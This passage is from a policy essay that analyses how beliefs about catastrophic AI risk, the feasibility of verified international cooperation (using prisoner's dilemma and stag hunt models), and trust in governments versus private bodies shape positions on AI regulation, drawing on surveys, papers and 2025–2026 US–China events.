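*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes an argument of this kind. For the first premise, it cites prominent people, including Bengio, who put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Amodei, who put it at 10 to 25 per cent. For the second, it describes developers as caught in a collective action problem in which each might prefer everyone to stop but gains little by stopping alone. The quotations support the first premise well but can't support the rest of the argument, because a person can give a high probability of disaster without having any view on whether inspections work.

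In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known statement on catastrophic AI risk, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Tan (2025) notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of three competing companies, all signed it. The statement doesn't mention who should make the rules, or whether there should be any, which is probably one reason rivals could sign it together.

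Real people who accept the first premise have rejected each of the others.

In 2025, Steve Bannon signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but he would deal with China by cutting it off from American AI rather than through a treaty. Restrictions at home and an embargo abroad would be enough to prevent superintelligence only if Chinese laboratories couldn't build it without American technology.

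Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2023 that he worried about an existential risk from AI, which he defined as a great many people harmed or killed. In another interview that month, he said that nobody in government could get the rules right and that the industry should set the first boundaries itself, though governments might later build on them. He was doubting the third premise, specifically government competence, and that doubt would apply to national rules as much as to a treaty.

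Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a failure to control superintelligence could be catastrophic. But he called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive, so each side would have an overwhelming reason to break the agreement. He wanted the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead that they could use some of their lead to work on safety. This is very close to the plan of the imaginary adviser Ben.

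Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and originator of d/acc, accepts the first four premises but rejects the fifth. He considers AI uniquely dangerous among technologies, but distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power over it.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of extinction from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that even a high probability of catastrophe may be worth accepting for people now alive, because without a radical advance in medicine they will all die anyway. He compares this to a risky operation for a fatal disease. He counts only the interests of existing people and leaves room for a short pause near the end of AI development, so his argument isn't a general case against caution. Anyone who finds it convincing still has a reason to reject the sixth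 premise while accepting the first.

This kind of disagreement also divides the community that takes the first premise most seriously. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, labels one camp "Race to superintelligence 'safely'". One reader commented with dismay that most of the movement's money and influence seemed to be in that camp. This is only an impression, but everyone in the exchange already accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous.

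A defender of the argument can reply that the premises are connected. If every government feared a loss of control enough, each would have a selfish reason to stop, and an agreement would be easier to reach and keep. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defends a version of this view. After experts expressed alarm in 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. The paper treats this sequence as evidence that fear of losing control drives state policy.

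The reply is partly right, since a government's estimate of the danger is bound to affect what it would give up to avoid it. But the Declaration and the network of institutes did not oblige anyone to stop building anything, and governments may have joined for other reasons, such as influence over future standards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concedes that greater concern doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in policy. Fear may make the fourth premise more plausible, but it does not resolve Buterin's worry about a global authority, which would grow with the authority's power.

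### International rules without the fear of extinction

People can also support international rules without believing that AI could cause human extinction. In response to the 2023 statement, the roboticist Noel Sharkey said that AI posed no existential threat and that there was no evidence for one. He had also spent years campaigning for a treaty against autonomous weapons. A person can support that treaty without predicting superintelligence, if they believe that machines should not decide whom to kill and that armies will not give up such weapons while their enemies keep them.

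Concern about inequality can also lead people to support international rules. In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI, citing largely discrimination, inequality, threats to work and the use of AI in war. A country with no large AI companies of its own has a similar but more practical reason to support such rules, because its parliament can do little about decisions made in California or Beijing, even if those decisions transform its labour market.

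One of Field's respondents combined the two concerns. Asked for the main misconception about catastrophic risk, the respondent said that people expect it to come from rogue AI. The respondent instead expected slow damage to society, including more military confrontation due to autonomous weapons and inequality caused by automation. Field did not ask what rules the respondent wanted, but several of these harms cross borders.

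Critics of the extinction debate are therefore easy to misclassify. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts the hostile response to the open letters of 2023, one of which called for a pause in AI research. Some critics suspected the signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and nearly all complained that the letters neglected harms AI was already causing. Many who rejected the warning also wanted robust regulation, as Bristow and colleagues noted, so they were not accelerationists.

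### What the public chose

These cases prove that the combinations exist, but not that they are common. The conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg ran in seven countries in December 2025 gives some idea of how common they are among the general public.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, whose features varied at random, and had to pick one proposal from each pair. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. For example, one proposal might offer rules that strengthen safety, written by technology firms and applied nationally, while the other might offer rules that strengthen innovation, written by government authorities and applied internationally.

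A single choice reveals little, because the respondent might have picked the first package for its safety or for its national scope. Over 256,302 proposals, however, chance combines safety with every other feature about equally often, and the influence of those other features averages out. The effect of safety is then the difference between two shares:

*effect of safety = share of safety proposals chosen − share of innovation proposals chosen*

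Across the seven countries, respondents picked about 56 per cent of the safety proposals they saw and about 44 per cent of the innovation proposals, a 12-point gap. The preferences for government and for international rules were 2.9 points each.

The effects are roughly additive, so they also imply a ranking of whole proposals. A safety proposal written by firms and applied nationally, the less popular option on both features, would win about 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 47 per cent for an innovation proposal with the more popular option on both. On average, people would accept institutional features they liked less to get the objective they wanted.

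The averages hide large differences between countries. In the table, positive figures are percentage-point preferences for the option named at the top of the column, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
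| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |

Americans strongly preferred safety but had practically no preference between national and international rules. Indians clearly preferred international rules but had at most a weak preference for safety. These two results would be hard to explain if wanting caution led people to support international institutions. China and the United States were the only two of the seven countries whose citizens did not favour international rules, and they are also the countries whose participation a treaty on frontier AI would most need.

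The advantage of international rules also varied by subject, from 5.0 points for warfare to 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing, while the preference for safety stayed between 11.8 and 13.7 points. People who want international rules may therefore want them for military AI in particular, as Sharkey does, and care much less about who regulates AI in the workplace.

Lundgren and Tallberg's supplement reports that respondents who saw AI as a risk differed from others mainly in leaning further towards safety over innovation. Their preferences about who writes the rules, and at what level, were "less affected", though perceived risk may still have had a small effect. Attitudes to cooperation mattered more to whether respondents preferred international rules. People unwilling to give up any sovereignty to solve global problems had essentially no preference between national and international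 rules, so the support for international rules came from the others.

Perceived AI risk and internationalism were also nearly unrelated. Their correlation was −0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, so people who saw AI as a risk were, if anything, slightly less internationalist. The general opinion that AI needs regulation correlated more closely with internationalism (0.23) than with perceived risk (0.11), though all three correlations are weak.

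Some of the weaker preferences may not be very settled. The advantage of government over firms was 4.0 points larger in the second set of questions than in the first, an increase greater than the average advantage over the whole survey. The preference for international rules grew by 2.8 points in the third set, while the preference for safety did not change significantly. Perhaps people came to the survey with a view about safety and worked out their views on institutions as they answered. Inattention does not seem to explain the main results. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were, if anything, slightly stronger among those who passed.

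The largest limitation for this question is how the experiment measured risk. Respondents placed AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to human society. Someone worried about fake videos could score high, while someone who expected AI to cure cancer but also gave it a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone might reasonably choose the midpoint. The comparison between high and low perceived risk excludes people at the midpoint. The experiment is therefore about general wariness of AI, which includes more than fear of catastrophe.

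The results also cannot be taken as the views of people who negotiate treaties. The 1,632 "elite" respondents in the study qualified by education, income and occupation. Compared with people who had none of these advantages, their preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker and their preference for government 8.6 points stronger, while the difference on international rules was 1.5 points and not significant. But this group includes people such as well-paid dentists, and would include a minister or the head of an AI company only by chance. Officials see classified assessments and have to answer to allies, and executives have to answer to investors. Unlike the respondents, neither group chooses between two packages with everything else held equal.

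### Speed and institutions

Perceived risk still predicts a great deal about an actor's views on AI, and it would be a good choice for a classification limited to one question. In Field's survey, it was associated with how soon experts wanted AGI. In the experiment, it was associated with respondents' strongest preference, which was for safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk supported regulation more, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, after accounting for age, education, country and several other characteristics.

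However, nearly all of those results concern speed or caution. Perceived risk is a good guide to whether someone wants AI to slow down, but a much poorer guide to whether they want that done through a treaty, a national regulator or company promises. The press tends to conflate the two questions because the most prominent calls for a slowdown often include a proposal for international control.

The strongest exception is probably among people with the highest risk estimates. Someone almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, cannot be satisfied with restraint in one country and has little reason to worry about losing benefits that nobody would live to enjoy. That person will find most of the other premises easier to accept, and perceived risk may predict support for a treaty rather well. At 10 or 20 per cent, the estimates Bengio and Amodei have given, support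 depends much more on the other premises.

Field asked about catastrophe, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked about international rules, but neither study asked about both. A better test would put both questions to the same people, preferably including some who work in foreign ministries and AI companies, and ask separately how bad the disaster would be, when they expect it and what would cause it. If those who gave a 20 per cent chance of extinction chose a treaty about as often as those who gave 1 per cent, the two axes would be as separate as the public data suggest.

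## Beliefs about whether countries can cooperate

Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous, and that no country can remove the danger alone, still has to judge whether rival governments would cooperate. This feasibility belief has three parts: whether rivals would sign an agreement, whether they would comply with it, and whether anyone could detect cheating in time to respond. The answers can differ, though people often combine them in one remark, such as "China would never go along with it". A government could sign readily because it meant to cheat. Another could refuse to sign but still limit its AI development because it feared its own systems. Even excellent inspectors would be little use if a cheating country needed only a few weeks to gain an unbeatable lead.

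### Two games with the same danger

Researchers often use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to argue about whether countries can cooperate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model in which two countries each either develop AGI at a steady pace or accelerate by spending less effort on safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the steady one has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

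Suppose B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is 4. The first table shows the results if being first is worth 26, and the second if it is worth 10. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| A = 26 | Rival stays steady | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay steady | 14, 14 | 4, 16 |
| Accelerate | 16, 4 | 10, 10 |

| A = 10 | Rival stays steady | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
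| Stay steady | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Accelerate | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a country a higher payoff whether its rival stays steady (16 rather than 14) or accelerates (10 rather than 4), so both accelerate and get 10, although both would get 14 if they stayed steady. The second is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can only bring down a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Here a country does best by matching its rival, staying steady if the rival stays steady (6 rather than 4) and accelerating if the rival accelerates (2 rather than 0).

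The danger is 4 in both tables. In this model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. Two advisers who agree exactly about the danger can therefore recommend opposite policies if they disagree about the prize for coming first. In the second table, advisers who agree on every number can still recommend opposite policies if one expects the rival to hold back and the other doesn't.

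Several authors think the real race is closer to a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reason for racing is also a reason against it. People want to be first because they expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it would, a rival has a motive to attack before the system is finished, a loss of control would be catastrophic, and whoever directs the system could overthrow their own government.

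*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule of thumb for when the race becomes a stag hunt. If extinction would be as bad as winning would be good, the chance of extinction must pass 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if extinction would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and to 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning much more than these ratios imply.

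The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that if advanced AI is as dangerous as people fear, building it amounts to firing it, and that a side that held back and was betrayed could not retaliate. The rule of thumb shows that neither side necessarily wants to cheat a rival that is certain to comply, but it doesn't show how certain either side can be or needs to be. Ash's worry about ending up helpless is relevant to both questions.

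The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* accounts for differences in capability and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable countries, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause is stable under its formulas once a loss of control is about 0.76 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 2.2 times as bad, each country would pause even if the other raced. If one country is ahead, the leader may prefer to pause, but the laggard may see a chance to catch up. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

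This model and Abraham and colleagues' model both assume that the two countries see the same danger. A real government has to guess what the other believes, and beliefs about whether countries can cooperate depend largely on that guess.

### How sure a government has to be

Suppose a government is choosing between an agreement and an open race. If the agreement holds, the government ends up better off than in the race by an amount G. If the rival cheats, it ends up worse off by L. With a probability q that the agreement holds, the expected gain from signing is qG − (1 − q)L, and that is positive when

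*q > L / (G + L)*

If G is 10 and L is 30, the threshold is 75 per cent, so a government that thinks the agreement has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding should refuse to sign. If G is 30 and L is 10, the threshold is 25 per cent, and the same government should sign.

The probability q covers both compliance and detection. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of complying, and inspectors would catch half of any cheating early enough to undo it, then q is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, which is enough even for the first government. Early warning can also reduce the harm from betrayal. If it cuts L from 30 to 10 while G stays at 10, the threshold drops to 0.5. The chance that a rival would sign at all matters less here, because a government loses little from a rejected offer if it does not slow down while waiting.

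More alarm need not lower the threshold, but it does in Abraham and colleagues' model. In that model, G is c, the shared cost, and L is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which does not depend on the danger. The thresholds for the two tables are 0.6 and 0.33, and a larger c would reduce both.

This happens because, in the model, acceleration is equally dangerous whoever does it. The imaginary adviser Ben instead expects his own country to be careful with superintelligence and its rival to be careless, so the more dangerous the technology is, the worse it would be to let the rival have it first. If new evidence doubles both G, from 10 to 20, and L, from 30 to 60, Ben's threshold stays at 0.75. If the evidence doubles G but triples L to 90, his threshold rises to 0.82, so he is less inclined to want a treaty even though he is more frightened.

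*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an argument of this kind from Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty. He wrote that governments alarmed enough to take the safety risk seriously would also have realised that economic and military predominance was at stake. In his view, the same discovery raises both G and L.

Katzke and Futerman, who favour cooperation, give a numerical example of a state that fears extinction and races anyway. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If an agreement cut the chance of China building it from 20 per cent to 5, the United States ought to hold back, even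 though it would still put the risk of losing control at 10 per cent.

Whether countries can cooperate also depends on how soon people expect AGI. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first table and a 10 per cent chance of arrival each round, mutual restraint is stable if steady progress brings each country at least 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 2. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant, but governments also have the least reason to negotiate one then.

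### Whether anyone would catch a cheat

*The Manhattan Trap* draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to describe a general problem in arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a state's other military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that are widespread and whose civilian and military uses look alike.

That describes AI well, and Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, since building it would currently require enormous data centres visible to satellites. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls on the chips themselves could supplement satellite monitoring. They also think that q need not be very high, because a kept agreement would be so much better than a race.

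*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more guarded, concluding that no single verification method is comprehensive but that several together might work if governments had the political will. Verification could become much harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs and distributed training lets developers spread the work over many smaller sites. Katzke and Futerman give both trends less attention than they deserve, mentioning them in a footnote.

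An estimate of q needs to specify a date and what the agreement would limit. Someone could reasonably give 0.8 to a cap on giant training runs today and 0.4 to the same cap five years from now. That drop would give the treaty's supporters a reason to hurry and sceptics a reason to ask what happens when inspectors can no longer detect the training runs.

### Positions since 2024

Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for a national lead is close to the pessimistic end of the axis. His main doubt, which concerns the third part of the belief, is that a country could break out of an agreement so quickly that detecting the violation would not help. He also questions how well climate treaties have worked, and considers climate the easier problem.

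In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead. They argue that any state racing for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. Deterrence doesn't require states to sign or comply with anything, but they must be able to see what their rivals are doing. The proposal therefore reflects doubt about treaties but considerable confidence in detection.

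Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless, though they think it might take the risk if the rival's systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were more favourable to deterrence in their earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where they suggest that it could provide time in which cooperation might work.

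*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty MIRI published in November 2025, would require each party under its first article to ban the development of superintelligence on its territory, along with activities that materially advance it. Some AI work could continue, but only by parties and under international supervision. Each party must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from developing superintelligence. The draft's commentary compares it with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains an existing threat, whereas the draft is meant to prevent one from arising.

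A treaty with so much supervision does not rely on trust, and it doesn't show that its drafters think success is likely. Someone nearly certain that a race would kill everyone has a very large G and a small L, because betrayal would leave a country little worse off than racing would. That person might propose a treaty even with a q of 5 per cent, so a proposal is at least as much evidence of a low threshold as of a high q.

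In July 2026, AI industry employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. That step doesn't require cooperation from rivals, but the second requires it from other companies and the third from governments, including China's. Someone with a q of zero could still support the first step, so we can infer little about whether a person thinks cooperation is feasible from their support for "pacing" unless we know which step they mean.

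Later that month the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The main difference is that Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

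Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state media article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

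These are real steps, but they are weak evidence of either government's q for a treaty. A government loses almost nothing by holding a dialogue with an insincere counterpart. With a G of 1 and an L of 0.1, the threshold is 0.09, so even a government that is very pessimistic about arms control should agree to talk. The statement on military decisions is a bigger promise, but Bessent described no way for either country to check what happens inside the other's command system.

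### Belief or excuse

Saying "the other side would cheat" is convenient because it blames foreigners and lets the speaker avoid admitting to other motives, such as a wish to dominate or to protect an industry. If the claim reflects a real belief about q, the speaker should revise it when the evidence about compliance or detection changes.

Whether a person would fund research on verification can help show if doubts about verification are their real objection to a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concerns a national project to build AGI, yet it recommends that an American national laboratory develop ways to verify treaties, so that the government could still switch to a coordinated delay. Someone who sincerely doubts that verification would work but wishes it would might well recommend this. An official who calls verification impossible and also opposes research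 on it probably has a different objection, although they might think the research hopeless or fear that it would expose secrets.

People can oppose international AI rules for reasons other than an expectation of cheating. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. He could want these things and still believe that China would fully honour a treaty, so his statements don't justify placing him at the pessimistic end of this axis. Xi's calls for coordination don't establish that China would comply, either, because he can make them without giving anything up.

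Optimists should face the same test. If Anna would stay in her treaty even after inspectors had twice found hidden data centres, her confidence in it is not a forecast that it will work.

Pessimism may also be sincere and self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt, a government that expects its rival to race should race, and the rival, seeing this, should do the same. Each then has good evidence for what it believed at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever they expect of each other. Whether pessimism can be self-fulfilling therefore depends on which game better describes the real situation.

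Rendall and colleagues fear that something like this is under way. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and American politicians and executives now speak of a race as a fact. Yet Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could persuade it to start. Their opponents can point out that in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. The two sides disagree, among other things, about how far a company's plans reflect those of the Chinese state.

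Precautions can also look like hostility. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An American who expects China to cheat on any agreement will see the restriction as prudent, while a Chinese official may take it as proof that the United States intends to win.

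Pessimists can reasonably reply that trusting too easily is also risky, especially for a leader whose rival is looking for a chance to catch up, and that arms control was rare long before anyone talked about an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), based on wargames, found that the best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and eventually adopting treaties with rigorous verification. But a government that expects superintelligence in two or three years could accept these findings and conclude that it is too late to act on them.

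If China and the United States report AI accidents to each other promptly for a year, that should raise each country's estimate of q somewhat. An optimist would say that governments should therefore begin now with steps that require little of them, such as an incident channel, to learn whether a rival keeps small promises. A year of prompt reporting won't show what either country would do with a six-month lead, however, because a country waiting for a better chance to cheat would keep small promises too.

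## Trust in governments and trust in markets to make the rules

Even if rival countries agreed to cooperate on AI, someone would still have to write the rules and make companies follow them. The mode of governance axis orders actors by whether they trust public authorities or private bodies, such as firms, industry associations and certifiers, to do this.

This axis is separate from how strict the rules should be. The large payment-card companies are private, but they set detailed security rules for shops that accept their cards, and a shop that breaks them can face fines or lose the ability to take card payments. A law might only require AI developers to publish a safety policy of their own choosing once a year. Someone who prefers the law because elected representatives passed it is at the public end of this axis, even if the law requires little.

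Who makes the rules is also a separate question from who owns the companies that follow them. Governments write safety rules for privately owned airlines, and some state-owned companies follow accounting standards set by the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body. The question of who should own and direct frontier AI falls under locus of control.

Many positions fall between trusting governments and trusting markets, because different bodies can write the rules, check compliance and punish violations. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, which would certify that developers had met a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.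 In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, the public slightly preferred governments to firms as rule-makers, but the options did not include a mixed arrangement of this kind.

### Why people trust one or the other

The usual case for public rules has five premises:

1. AI can harm people who neither built the system nor bought it.
2. A firm that pays to prevent such harm bears a cost its rivals avoid, so competition discourages it from paying.
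3. Only a public authority can compel firms that would rather not take part.
4. The people who bear the harm should be able to hold the rule-makers to account.
5. The rules that governments would actually write would be better than the alternatives.

Advocates of private governance don't necessarily reject the first two premises. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day while the police investigate each case and the developer has little duty to prevent the next one. He thinks this would be unjust to taxpayers and wants developers to bear some of the cost. He answers the third premise by proposing to reward firms for joining rather than compel them. That works only if the legal protection is worth more to a firm than the cost of meeting the standard, and the most reckless firm may be the hardest to persuade.

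Many civil society groups support the fourth premise. WISERD's *Civil society perspectives on AI in the EU* analysed 400 position papers that governments, businesses and non-governmental organisations sent to the European Commission. The main theme was civil society's role as a watchdog, and respondents thought that regulation would lack legitimacy without it. Unlike a private certifier, a ministry in a democracy answers to voters. But this argument is weaker across borders, because a voter in Kenya can't dismiss a regulator in Brussels or Washington.

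Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. One doubt is about speed. Ball points out that many rules for frontier AI use fixed thresholds to define which models they cover. Developers then began to improve models through large amounts of extra training after the initial stage, and many of the thresholds would not have covered the resulting "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. Dickinson (2026) adds in *Law Proofing the Future* that rulemaking in American agencies has become so burdensome that they often avoid updating their rules.

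Another doubt is whether governments know enough to make good rules. Dickinson argues that no one knows whether stopping some deceptive political deepfakes is worth losing the parody that people won't make for fear of a lawsuit, and that legislators who act anyway are presuming knowledge they lack. But no one knows how much harm the deepfakes would do if left alone either, so ignorance alone doesn't favour inaction. On technical expertise, Ball concedes that by most accounts the British and American governments had staffed their AI safety institutes with able people. He worries more that legislatures will fail to fund regulators, and cites the American agency that enforces export controls on advanced chips, which has lacked money and worked with outdated computer systems despite support from both parties.

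Ball and Dickinson share many of these doubts, but Ball wants competition among private certifiers. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to courts, which can apply general law on fraud, negligence and contract to new cases. Judges are public authorities, so Dickinson's position reflects distrust of legislatures and agencies rather than of the state as such, and it does not belong at the private end of the axis.

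Both remedies have drawbacks. Developers who can choose their certifier may choose a lenient one, as banks could with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Courts act mainly after someone has been hurt. That is tolerable when a chatbot defames a person, but useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Someone who fears human extinction will therefore find it hard to rely on courts, but could still prefer strict private certification to a government agency.

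### The same argument about capture, with opposite conclusions

The third doubt about governments is that the firms they regulate will end up controlling the rules. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. A company has much more at stake in a rule about its own industry than an individual member of the public does, so it will put more money and effort into influencing the rule. In a technical field, officials also depend on the company for information.

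*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes good rules that companies lobbied for and bad rules that governments wrote without industry influence.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*), and Dario Amodei rejected it too. Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after leaving his post (Fortune, 2026).

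Critics of large technology firms also use the term "regulatory capture". *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. Arguments that regulation is unnecessary, excessive or obsolete, such as "regulation stifles innovation", were among the most common.

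| | Opponents of regulation | Critics of large firms |
|---|---|---|
| What captured rules do | Burden small firms and protect large ones | Leave large firms too free |
| What happens without the rules | Competitors keep large firms in check | Large firms do as they like |
| Remedy | Fewer AI laws | Binding limits on dealings between officials and industry |

Dickinson's main example, California's 2018 privacy law, could support trust in either markets or governments. Legislators rushed the law through because they feared that voters would approve a stronger one by ballot. They relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements. The law also imposed costs that large firms could absorb more easily than small ones. Dickinson takes this as a reason to legislate less. A critic of large firms could reply that the lobbyists weakened what the public wanted,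 so the state should keep them out of drafting laws.

The two sides therefore agree that firms influence rules, but disagree about whether firms push for stricter or weaker ones and what would happen if there were none. There is limited evidence on the first question. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts early in 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to hurt competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a single model could cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested, much as Sacks alleges, that large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices so that rivals would have to meet the same standard.

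Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The channels of influence mentioned most often were agenda-setting, in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, in 13. Only one interviewee described companies overwhelming officials with information.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such swamping in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. But citations don't measure influence, and the result doesn't cover private meetings or agenda-setting, the channels that worried the experts.

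Companies can also warn about capture in order to defeat regulation, according to *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which recommends equal scepticism towards firms that lobby for rules and firms that lobby against them. Birhane and colleagues' method, on the other hand, could count it as capture when a company repeats Dickinson's argument, even if the argument is correct and the company believes it. Someone who complains about capture can be placed on this axis only once they say what they want instead.

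### What businesses and others told the European Commission

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) tested how far apart businesses and their critics were on AI regulation, using a consultation the European Commission held between February and June 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. If views ran from "for" to "against", the two groups should be at opposite ends. Of 1,216 responses, they removed those from private citizens, from outside the EU and from unidentified senders. That left 505, about 40 per cent of them from companies and business associations.

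The Commission had asked respondents to rate a series of items from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the answers into two scores. The score for concern covered six worries about AI, including danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights and discrimination. The score for stringency covered six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping, good training data and clear liability rules. These are the averages that their statistical models predict for each group:

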